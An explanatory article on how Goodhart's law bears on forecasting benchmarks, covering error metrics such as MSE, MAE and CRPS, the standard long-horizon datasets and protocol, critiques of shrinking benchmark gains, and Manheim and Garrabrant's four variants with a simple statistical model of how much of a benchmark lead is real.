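# Goodhart's law and benchmark error in forecasting research

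## What does a forecasting benchmark measure?

Forecasting research develops and compares methods for predicting a quantity's later values, such as electricity demand next week, a shop's sales next month, or the temperature in three days, from its earlier ones. Much of the recent work uses deep learning, in which a neural network with many adjustable parameters learns patterns from large amounts of data. To show that a new model improves on older ones, researchers run them all on a benchmark, which fixes the datasets, how each dataset is split, the forecast lengths, and the error measures. The model with the lowest average error ranks first.

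Critics of this practice cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it their target. They argue that researchers now build models to lower benchmark error, and that a lower error has become weak evidence of a more useful forecast. Whether they are right depends partly on what goes into calculating that error.

### The forecasting task

A time series is a sequence of values recorded over time, such as hourly electricity use. A forecast starts from an origin, the last moment for which the model has data. The model takes in a stretch of past values, called the look-back window, and predicts a number of steps ahead, called the horizon. With hourly data, a model with a look-back window of 96 and a horizon of 24 uses four days of history to predict the next day. Many datasets contain several series, such as one for each customer of a power company.

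A point forecast gives a single value for each future step. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution, often as quantiles. If the 0.9 quantile for tomorrow's demand is 14, the model gives a 90% chance that demand will be 14 or less. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) argue in *$t_0$*, a report on a pair of pretrained forecasting models, that most applications need probabilistic forecasts, because staffing and energy trading depend on how costly the worst plausible outcomes are. They also describe the two simplest baselines. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value over the whole horizon, and the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday.

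Researchers divide each dataset by date. They train the model on the earliest part, the training data. They use the next part, the validation data, to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and the last part, the test data, to score the model. *LagNet* (2026), which proposes a model for long horizons, keeps the version with the lowest validation error and scores it once on the test data. The score from a single forecast would depend on what happened in the period it covered, so evaluators usually move the origin, the point from which the forecast is made, forward through the test data and forecast again at each step. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, call this a rolling origin.

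### The error scores

Two scores dominate for point forecasts. Write $y_i$ for an outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast of it and $n$ for the number of forecasts. Mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) are then

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

Squaring gives large misses more weight. One error of 4 adds as much to MSE as sixteen errors of 1, but only as much to MAE as four. Many studies report the square root of MSE (RMSE), which is in the same units as the data.

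During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a *loss*, an error computed on the training data. Researchers then judge the model by a *metric* computed on the test data. The metric can use the same formula as the loss, but it may use a different one. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), for instance, lets each method train on whatever loss its designers prefer but uses MSE for both selection and scoring. The choice of formula matters because squared error favours forecasts near the mean of the possible outcomes, while absolute error favours forecasts near the median. For an item that sells on one day in four, a constant forecast of zero has the lowest MAE, even though it is useless for deciding how much to stock.

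A mismatch between training loss and evaluation metric can bias a comparison between models. Hewamalage and colleagues report papers in which every model is scored by mean absolute error (MAE), but only the proposed model is trained on absolute error, while its rivals are all trained on squared error. How much this usually matters is disputed. Hewamalage and colleagues cite Kolassa's argument that it makes little sense to optimise for one measure and evaluate by another, but also an empirical study by Koutsandreas and colleagues in which such a mismatch had an insignificant effect on final accuracy.

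The usual score for probabilistic forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A forecast can be drawn as a curve that gives, for every value, the probability that the outcome will be no higher. The actual outcome has a curve too, which is zero below the value that occurred and one from there upwards. CRPS squares the gap between the two curves at each value and adds up the results. The score is low when the forecast places most of its probability close to what happened, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. Benchmarks generally approximate CRPS from a set of quantiles, as *This Time is Different* (2025) does in evaluating its own pretrained model.

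These scores depend on the scale of the data. An MAE of 10 is small for a series that averages 1,000 but large for one that averages 1. Scaled errors account for this by dividing a model's error by a baseline's. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), for example, divides the model's MAE by the MAE of a naive or seasonal naive forecast on the training data, so a value below 1 means the model's error was smaller than the baseline's error on that data. If a series repeats exactly every season, the seasonal naive forecast has zero error and the MASE is undefined.

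### From many errors to one number

A benchmark score averages many individual errors. With 1,000 test windows, a horizon of 96 steps and seven series, $n$ in the formulas above is 672,000. Each error carries the same weight, whether it comes from the first hour of the forecast or the ninety-sixth, and whether the day was quiet or stormy.

Before averaging, researchers who work on long horizons usually standardise each series by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. *From Fixed Defaults to Calibrated Activation Policies for Long-Term Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes this procedure and notes that its software drops the last incomplete batch of test windows. Standardising stops the series with the largest numbers from dominating the total, a problem Hewamalage and colleagues find in multivariate studies that use raw MSE or MAE. It also removes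 units such as megawatts or dollars from the score. An MSE of 0.4 on standardised data means 0.4 squared standard deviations, and a model that always predicted the training mean would score about 1 if the test data resembled the training data.

Researchers often average the errors further. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) averages over four horizons in its main table, leaving one MSE and one MAE for each dataset. GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, combines results from 97 pairings of dataset and horizon into one figure. It divides each error by that of the seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean of the ratios, so halving the baseline's error in one pairing and doubling it in another cancel out. The larger of the two models that Meyer and colleagues released has an aggregate CRPS of 0.4738 on GIFT-Eval,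 a little under half that of the seasonal naive forecast.

Each average discards information. In *Time series benchmarks are broken* (2024), Magnus Ross plots two forecasts with the same average error over 100 steps. One is moderately good throughout, while the other is very good at first and worthless afterwards. Only the first is useful to someone who needs the value at step 100, but the published average doesn't show which forecast that is. *Forecast verification*, a reference website by meteorologists, warns that pooling results across conditions can also hide variations in performance and pull the result towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather.

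A method's rank can depend heavily on what is scored. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) compared forecasting methods on monthly sales data from Field Nation, an online marketplace for technicians. The company's own method, which takes the same month of last year and adjusts it for recent momentum, came second of 19 on forecasts of the market total but 23rd of 25 on forecasts for each of 1,887 customers. Because the two comparisons differed in a few other ways, Islam and Mohammed repeated both with the same 19 methods and the same eight forecast origins, and the method still fell from second to seventeenth. Individual customers' ups and downs largely cancel in the total, which moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month, against 32% for the median customer. Almost any method can fit a series that smooth. Both rankings are correct,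 but a finance department planning total revenue needs the first, while an account manager following one client needs the second.

### A flat forecast and a late one

Even on a single series, an average error can miss whether a model captures the shape of the outcomes. Suppose the outcomes repeat the cycle 10, 12, 14, 12. One model always predicts 12, while another predicts the right shape one step late.

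| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 | | |
| Flat forecast | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Late forecast | 12 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 4 | 2 |

The flat forecast is wrong by 2 at the trough and the peak and right in between. The late forecast is wrong by 2 at every step, so it has twice the error on both measures. Both predict 12 at the peak, so their errors there are equal, but the late forecast is also wrong at step 4, where it shows a peak that has already passed. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for dangerous weather, describes this double penalty as a weakness of RMSE: a forecast that has an event at the wrong time is penalized for a miss and a false alarm, while a forecast with no event is penalized only for the miss.

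Which forecast is more useful depends on the user. If the numbers are electricity demand, a utility deciding how much capacity to keep ready needs to know the size of the peak. The late forecast correctly gives 14, while the flat one would leave the utility 2 short. A battery operator who wants to discharge at the moment of highest demand needs to know when demand will peak. The late forecast is harmful for this purpose because it points to the wrong step, while the flat forecast only fails to give guidance.

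A forecast with a lifelike shape can still be the worse one. The naive method produces the late forecast when it predicts one step at a time, and on a chart that forecast follows the outcomes closely. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that on such charts the eye takes in the small horizontal distance between the lines, while the error lies in the vertical distance. They also show that the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series whose next change is pure chance, is a flat line at the last value. The pattern in the example above, however, is predictable, and a seasonal naive forecast with a period of four steps would have no error. Measures of shape therefore supplement measures of error. In tests of five neural-network designs on three datasets, *TopoCast* (2026) found that ranking models by MSE alone was misleading about how well they preserved the structure of a series, and that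 ranking them by structure alone was misleading about their error.

Suppose that at every step a probabilistic model assigns a probability of one quarter to 10, one half to 12 and one quarter to 14. Its average CRPS is 0.75, against 1 for the flat forecast. It doesn't show the utility when the peak will come, but it does show that demand reaches 14 a quarter of the time.

### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

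Meteorologists faced this problem long before deep learning. Allan Murphy, a pioneer in the evaluation of weather forecasts, observed that forecasters and users disagreed about what made a forecast good. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguished three meanings of "good".

*Consistency* is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement. A scoring rule can discourage it. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, and the score is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Stating 30% gives an expected error of 0.42, while stating 0% gives 0.30, so the forecaster scores better by misreporting. With squared differences, the expected error is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.30 for stating 0%. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.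 Outsiders cannot check consistency directly, as *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) points out, because the judgement exists only in the forecaster's mind. Consistency has no settled definition for a computer model, although McGovern and colleagues suggest that evaluators can encourage it by choosing measures that fit the model's purpose.

*Quality* is the match between forecasts and outcomes. MSE, MAE and CRPS each measure only part of it. *Forecast verification* lists nine aspects of quality that Murphy described, including bias (whether forecasts run too high or too low on average), reliability (whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time) and skill (accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast).

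*Value* is the benefit, in money or otherwise, to people who use the forecast to make decisions. Value can be high when quality is low, and the reverse. The same website describes a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots. The model would do poorly on standard scores, yet it could help a forecaster write a public warning. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is almost always right but helps almost nobody. Murphy noted that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may not even increase consistently with quality unless the evaluation accounts for quality's many aspects. A forecast could therefore improve on a single score while becoming less valuable.

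### Benchmark error, accuracy on new data and forecast value

Applying Murphy's scheme to machine learning requires dividing quality in two, because a model can have high quality on one set of data and low quality on another. *Benchmark error* is a model's average error on a benchmark's test data, which are old, fixed and public. *Accuracy on new data* is how close its forecasts come to outcomes that neither the model nor its designers could have known. *Forecast value* has the same meaning as in Murphy's scheme.

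Benchmark error is an estimate of accuracy on new data, and it can be too favourable. Researchers who try many models on the same test data may choose one that happens to suit those data. Hewamalage and colleagues note that even a careful rolling-origin test will grossly understate later error if a series jumps to a new level after the benchmark ends. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) measures accuracy on new data more directly, by scoring each model only on data that arrive after it enters the benchmark.

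Electricity price forecasting shows how benchmark error, accuracy on new data and value differ. Most power in Europe is sold at an auction held around noon on the day before delivery, so a trader needs one forecast a day, made before noon, for the 24 hours that start at midnight. Ross points out that a common benchmark set-up instead has models make a new forecast of the next 24 hours every hour. The benchmark error therefore measures how well a model predicts past prices in a slightly different task from the trader's. Accuracy on new data is how close the trader's daily forecasts come to, say, next month's prices. The value of those forecasts is how much they raise the trader's revenue or reduce its swings, which depends on the bids the trader makes with them.

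A forecast's value can also differ from one decision to the next. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one on several weather-dependent decisions and found that their ranking could change even between tasks that looked alike.

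## How did benchmark error become the measure of progress?

Forecasters judged methods by their error on unseen data long before deep learning. In 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues published the results of the first M competition. The organisers gave entrants the early part of 1,001 time series, withheld the end of each, and scored the forecasts against it, so a method could no longer win on theory or on a close fit to past data. Statistically sophisticated methods generally did not beat simple ones, and the ranking of methods changed with the error measure.

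Entrants had to commit to their forecasts before they saw the outcomes. This safeguard ended after each competition, when the outcomes became public. Codesota, a website that tracks benchmark records, now ranks models on the 100,000 series from the fourth competition, M4. Its list includes TiDE, a neural network released in 2023, five years after the M4 outcomes became public.

### From Informer to a standard protocol

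The usual test for long-horizon forecasting grew out of work on Informer, a model that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built to forecast hundreds of steps ahead when most methods aimed at 48 or fewer. Informer is a variant of the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. A standard Transformer compares every step of its input with every other step, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the input's length. Informer skips most of the comparisons that carry little information, and it predicts the whole horizon at once instead of step by step.

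To test it, Zhou and colleagues collected two years of readings from electricity transformers in two Chinese counties. The readings give the transformer's oil temperature, which the models had to forecast, and six measures of electrical load. These became the Electricity Transformer Temperature (ETT) datasets, with hourly versions named ETTh and 15-minute versions named ETTm. They also used the hourly electricity use of 321 clients and weather records from nearly 1,600 places in the United States. On the hourly data, the models forecast whole numbers of days ahead, mostly 1, 2, 7, 14 and 30. Zhou and colleagues scored every model by MSE and MAE, and in the last row of each results table they counted how often each model had the lowest error.

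Informer came first in 32 of 50 comparisons on single series, and a close variant of it came first in another 12. Many of the margins were wide. For forecasts of oil temperature 30 days ahead on ETTh1, Informer's MSE was 0.269, compared with 0.658 for DeepAR, an earlier neural network, and 0.659 for ARIMA, a classical statistical method.

Much of today's protocol comes from *Autoformer* (2021), another Transformer variant, although later papers often credit all of it to Informer. *Autoformer* used six groups of datasets, a look-back window of 96 steps and horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps (24 to 60 for the short Illness series), and reported a 38% average reduction in MSE. Its Weather dataset is different from Informer's dataset of the same name. Counting the four ETT files separately gives nine datasets, which *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) describes as the de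 facto standard.

| Dataset | What it records | Series | Interval | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Transformer oil temperature and load | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same, more often | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 |
| Electricity | Consumption of individual clients | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | Road occupancy at individual sensors | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
| Weather | Meteorological measurements | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
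| Exchange | Currency exchange rates | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 |
| Illness | Cases of influenza-like illness | 7 | 1 week | 966 |

The data splits are standard too. Researchers train on 12 months of ETT data, validate on four and test on four, and they divide most of the other datasets 70/10/20 (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026, *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*).

Adopting a single set of horizons made results easier to tabulate but harder to interpret. A horizon of 720 steps is 30 days on hourly data, seven and a half days on ETTm, five days on Weather and almost two years on Exchange. The first M competition had instead matched the horizon to the data, with six steps for yearly series, eight for quarterly and 18 for monthly.

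The group behind Autoformer later expanded its code into a general toolkit, the *Time Series Library (TSLib)*, released in February 2023. *TSGym* (2025), a study of design choices in forecasting models, describes it as one of the most popular repositories for time-series analysis, and Star History recorded 12,100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) in April 2026. TSLib's page has a leaderboard with gold, silver and bronze medals for each task, and the maintainers invite researchers to submit new models. In March 2024 they split the long-term forecasting ranking in two because papers had used different look-back windows. One ranking is for models given 96 past steps as input, and the other is for models whose designers searched for the best length.

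### What a shared test made possible

Standardisation made forecasting models easier to compare. A researcher who uses TSLib writes one file for the new model and a short script with its settings, and the shared code loads the data, trains the model and scores it. Nine datasets, four horizons and two metrics give 72 numbers, which anyone can compare with those in earlier papers. Because the scripts record the settings, others can also rerun the experiments.

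Researchers agree on the formula for MSE, but they have no comparable standard for reporting model size. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that papers disagree widely about how many parameters the same model has. For FITS, a small linear model, one paper gives 462 parameters on the Electricity data and another gives 133,600, a 289-fold difference. The two papers used different forecast horizons, but based on the parameter count in FITS's own code, that accounts for less than a factor of two.

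Shared data and code also let outsiders check researchers' claims about their own models. Critics used them to show that simple linear models beat the Transformers of the time. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* reports a larger check, in which the researchers ran eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks while searching for good settings.

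The checks have turned up faults in the protocol itself. Code that others inherited from Informer drops the last incomplete batch of test windows, so a model's score depends on the batch size. The developers of FITS and of the TFB benchmark both documented the bug. When Ait Yahia and colleagues looked at 16 official repositories in September 2026, five still dropped those windows by default, as did a sixth that predates the bug report. The developers of xPatch, one of the five, keep the faulty setting so that their numbers match published ones, and they report corrected results separately. A common protocol makes such a mistake easier to find, but researchers who correct it can no longer compare their results with older tables.

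### Shrinking gains

The margins by which new models improve on earlier ones have narrowed since Informer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters*, tracked the errors of new models on four standard benchmarks. On ETT, the relative improvement fell from 14.98% in 2022 to 7.77% in 2023, 3.93% in 2024 and 3.51% in 2025. If each figure is relative to the year before, the error still fell by about 27% over the four years.

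Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much room is left. They trained five models on each of 940 series from a public archive, with a look-back window and horizon of 96 steps, and kept the lowest error for each series. They then gave each series a complexity score. To calculate it, they cut the series into windows of 192 steps, measured how strongly each frequency appears in each window, and added up how much those strengths vary between windows. The lowest MSE rose with complexity $C$ roughly as

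$$\text{MSE} \approx e^{0.0053\,C} - 1.$$

Nearly all the series in ETT, Electricity, Weather and Exchange had errors below this curve. Wang and colleagues conclude that forecasts for these datasets are probably as accurate as they can get, but that forecasts for many series in Traffic could still improve.

That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. The curve runs through the middle of a scatter of points (correlation 0.78), and each point is the best result from only five existing models. A series below the curve has a lower error than is typical for its complexity, but a better model may be possible. The study also covers only forecasts of one series at a time. Still, it comes from the group that runs TSLib, which announced it on the library's page as a response to researchers' confusion about minor improvements on standard benchmarks.

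### The argument that the score has become the goal

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that long-term forecasting research has turned into a contest over benchmark tables. Their argument has five steps:

1. Results tables work as leaderboards, even when nobody calls them that.
2. Small reductions in average error decide which model counts as the state of the art, and influence which models researchers cite and adopt.
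3. Researchers therefore design models to lower the score.
4. The score leaves out much of what forecasters care about: trend, seasonality, lasting changes in how a series behaves, and the decisions that depend on the forecast.
5. A lower error therefore need not mean better forecasting.

They do not want to abolish benchmarks, and propose adding measures of structure and of usefulness for decisions.

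The claim about leaderboards is plausible. Informer's table already had a row that counted wins, and TSLib awards medals. OpenCodePapers, another public ranking, has a separate list for ETTh1 at a horizon of 336 steps. Six neighbouring entries on that list, from 2023 and 2024 papers, have MSEs of 0.391, 0.392, 0.395, 0.398, 0.401 and 0.401.

To show how small the differences have become, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto print a sample table with three recent methods, which they label A, B and C. Across two datasets and four horizons, the gap in MSE between the best and worst of the three ranges from 0.001 to 0.027. These are the results for ETTm1:

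| Horizon | MSE: A | MSE: B | MSE: C | MAE: A | MAE: B | MAE: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.351 |
| 192 | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.379 | 0.372 | 0.378 |
| 336 | 0.381 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.401 |
| 720 | 0.439 | 0.466 | 0.453 | 0.439 | 0.431 | 0.438 |

Method A has the lowest MSE at every horizon, but also the highest or joint highest MAE. Method B has the lowest MAE throughout, so either method could be ranked first on this dataset, depending on the metric. B's designers may simply have trained it on absolute error, but the table doesn't show whether they did.

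Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask, "When a model reduces MSE by 0.003, what has truly improved?" On standardised data, a fall in MSE from 0.312 to 0.309 lowers the root mean squared error from about 0.559 to 0.556 standard deviations, or half a percent. Few users would notice if every forecast improved by that much. But the same average improvement could come from a fall of 0.3 in one window in every hundred, with no change in the rest. If those windows held the demand peaks, a power company might care a great deal.

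### Do small gains decide what gets published?

Saqur and colleagues make the strongest claim about publication, writing that acceptance at prestigious conferences "has largely rested on" tiny MSE improvements on the standard datasets. They give no count of papers to support this. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto don't measure incentives either. They say that tables like their sample dominate at major conferences, and they make much of their case about research culture by posing questions. People in the field may well recognise the pattern both papers describe, but that is weak evidence of how reviewers decide.

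A proper test would check whether, among otherwise similar submissions, those that claim larger gains are accepted more often. Some of the data is available because ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps its reviews of rejected papers online. Counting the datasets and metrics in each year's papers would show whether evaluation has narrowed. Wang and colleagues' yearly figures come closest to such a measurement, but they track only the size of the gains.

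Some published work also fits the claim poorly. Ait Yahia and colleagues review about 35 models that compete mainly on being small or fast. TimeBase, published in 2025 at ICML, another leading conference, needs 396 parameters to forecast 720 steps from the previous 720, while an ordinary linear model needs 519,120. In one comparison on Electricity, its average MSE was 0.167, against 0.169 for PatchTST, a widely used Transformer. That 0.002 improvement would not have justified publication by itself, but TimeBase's designers still needed the usual error table to show that the smaller model was no less accurate.

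It is harder to establish whether researchers design their models around the score. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto cite a warning in *There Are No Champions* that new models may increasingly rely on complex designs and dataset-specific set-ups. The shrinking gains on ETT fit that account, but they would look the same if researchers were making honest progress towards a limit. The xPatch developers kept a known bug so that their results would be comparable with published ones. This is a clearer case of published tables influencing researchers, although it concerns how they test a model rather than how they design it.

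### What the score leaves out

A model that misses trend or seasonality usually has a higher average error, even though, as Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto point out, the average doesn't measure either one separately. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted linear models to ETTh1 and restricted them to the slower fluctuations in the look-back window. When the restriction hid the daily cycle, the MSE at a horizon of 720 was 0.71. It fell to 0.51 when the models could use the basic daily cycle, and to 0.43 when they could also use the finer detail of its shape. Benchmark error is therefore quite informative about seasonality when only one of two models captures the cycle, but much less so when both capture it and their errors differ by 0.003.

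A series that jumps suddenly gives the critics a better example. One model may treat the jump as a lasting shift, while another treats it as a disturbance and smooths it out. The forecast closer to the recorded values has the lower MSE, but Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto point out that an analyst who wants the underlying trend might prefer the smooth forecast even if its error is higher. That is a fair objection to scoring against the recorded values, though not necessarily to squared error, because an evaluator could use MSE to score both forecasts against monthly averages instead.

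In their own experiment, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ran DLinear, a simple linear model, on the oil temperatures in ETTm2 and plotted the forecast windows with the highest MSE, the lowest MSE and the MSE closest to the average. They made the same plots for other variables and for four more models, including Informer and Autoformer. The plots show that a model's error varies a great deal from window to window, but they include no case of a model with a lower average error making worse forecasts. Because the windows were chosen by MSE, the plots mostly describe how that score is distributed.

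For the step from error to usefulness, they turn to financial trading, where many traders follow exponential moving averages of a price. Such an average updates each day by

$$m_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1},$$

where $x_t$ is today's price and $\alpha$ is usually $2/(N+1)$ for an average labelled with $N$ days. A simple rule is to hold an asset while its price is above the average and sell when it falls below. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto cite studies suggesting that strategies of this kind can make money over long periods, even though nobody designed the averages to minimise forecast error.

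A steadily rising price shows how much the two aims can differ. If the price rises by 1 every day, its 20-day average is 9.5 below today's price. As a forecast of tomorrow's price, the average would be off by 10.5, and the naive forecast by only 1. Yet a trader following the average would hold, which is correct, while the naive forecast predicts no change and so gives no reason to hold or sell.

The example shows that a signal can make money without being an accurate forecast, but not that choosing forecasting models by MSE leads traders to worse ones. The trader never uses the moving average to predict the price, and the example compares no forecasting models. To show that, someone would have to feed two models' forecasts into the same trading rule and find that the model with the lower error earned less. Raeth and Ludwig's comparison of weather models on several decisions comes closer to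 such a test.

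## What does Goodhart's law say, and which form of it could apply here?

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had had the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted by a central-banking blog, the British economist Charles Goodhart writes that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of the decline. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

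Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. His paper, republished as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), was about Britain's troubles with a new approach to monetary policy after 1971.

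The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the same decade. The more decision-makers rely on an indicator, he wrote, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. Campbell believed such tests could be good indicators of achievement as long as teachers aimed at general competence.

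The most quoted wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article about audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who adapted it from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Strathern's version is broader than Goodhart's and Campbell's and doesn't explain why the measure fails. The reason matters for forecasting benchmarks because a larger test set can reduce the effect of luck but won't correct a score that rewards the wrong kind of forecast.

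### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a Goodhart effect can occur. In each, optimisation causes the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for favorable noise. The forecasting model with the best score is probably good, but it probably also happens to suit the particular months in the test data. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact measure.

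In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Among weak forecasting models, a lower error usually reflects something useful. For example, the linear models that Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted to ETTh1 improved sharply once they could use the daily cycle. Among models that all capture the cycle, further reductions might come from something else, such as flattening peaks that the model cannot time, so it is extrapolation to assume that the last 0.003 reduction in error means the same as the first 0.2.

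Models can fail under extreme conditions without an extremal Goodhart effect. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) give an example in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*. When Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in February 2021, electricity demand models that had low error on held-out data faced record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor outages all at once. The storm, not the search for a low score, took the models outside the range of their test data. Their failure would be an extremal Goodhart effect only if choosing models by benchmark error had favoured those that fail worst in storms.

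The *causal* variant arises when someone changes the proxy, or something connected to it, without producing the corresponding change in the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an imperfect judge, gives the example of answer length. Length correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it better. The bug inherited from Informer's code is an even simpler case in forecasting, because changing the test batch size changes the benchmark error but leaves every forecast the same.

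The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with its own goals. Conference reviewers want better forecasting and use the results table as a proxy for it. Authors want their papers accepted and know that reviewers will look at the table. They can choose datasets on which their model does well, or put more effort into tuning its hyperparameters than those of its rivals.

Evidence that benchmark error has become misleading does not show that anyone has cheated, because every variant of Goodhart's law can occur without dishonesty. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so a script that picks the lowest number in a spreadsheet can produce both. A causal effect requires an intervention, but the person who makes it may not know that it affects only the score. Only the adversarial variant depends on people pursuing a different aim, and they may still be sincere. For example,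 an author who believes in a new model may tune it for weeks and run the older ones with default settings.

### How much of a lead is real?

A simple model shows how large the regressional effect should be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between measure and goal. In a comparison of forecasting models, let $M$ be how far a model's benchmark MSE lies below the average of all the models, and $G$ how far its MSE on new data lies below the average there. Higher values of both are then better, and $\xi$ includes any luck with the test data.

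Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent across models and follow normal distributions centred on zero. For a model with score $m$, the expected goal is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\text{var}(G)}{\text{var}(G)+\text{var}(\xi)}\,m.$$

If the goal and the discrepancy have equal variance, half of any benchmark lead is expected to carry over to new data. A model whose benchmark MSE is 0.004 below average should then have an MSE about 0.002 below average on new data. If the discrepancy has three times the variance of the goal, only a quarter of the lead is expected to carry over.

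The fraction of a lead that is real depends on how much the models differ as well as on how noisy the benchmark is. If luck has a standard deviation of 0.002 and true quality has a standard deviation of 0.02, 99% of a lead is real. If the models become so similar that the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.001, only 20% is real. A benchmark can therefore become less informative because the models on it have converged, with no change in anyone's behaviour.

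This is a mild form of Goodhart's law. The model with the best score is still the best choice, because the formula shrinks every lead by the same fraction and leaves the order unchanged. The mistake is to assume that the model's true lead is as large as its measured lead. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, since anyone who can estimate the two variances can correct for it.

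The assumption of independence is important. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the goal and the discrepancy to have a covariance $c$. The fraction then becomes

$$\frac{\text{var}(G)+c}{\text{var}(G)+\text{var}(\xi)+2c}.$$

They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which keeps the fraction positive, but without that assumption it can be negative. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the discrepancy has variance 4 and $c$ is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and each extra point of score comes with an expected loss of a quarter of a point on the goal.

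That could happen only if whatever raises the score tends to harm the goal. There is no obvious reason for luck in a test period to do this, so independence is a reasonable starting assumption for the gap between benchmark error and accuracy on new data. Independence is a much less safe assumption if $G$ stands for forecast value. A model might lower its MSE by flattening the peaks in its electricity demand forecasts, which could also make it less useful to a utility.

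### Why rare, large discrepancies matter

More selection can also do harm when the discrepancy is independent of the goal but has a heavy-tailed distribution. A normal distribution has thin tails, so values many standard deviations from the mean almost never occur. In a power-law distribution, which has heavy tails, values far larger than the rest occasionally occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated how the relationship between $M$ and $G$ changes as one keeps a smaller and smaller fraction of top scorers.

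With normal distributions, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers fades towards zero extremely slowly, and the expected value of their goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. When the goal lies between 0 and 1, heavier tails in the discrepancy give worse results. If the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises and then levels off, so further selection is useless. If it follows a power law, the expected goal rises and then falls back to its value without selection. As it falls, the top scores and the goal are negatively related.

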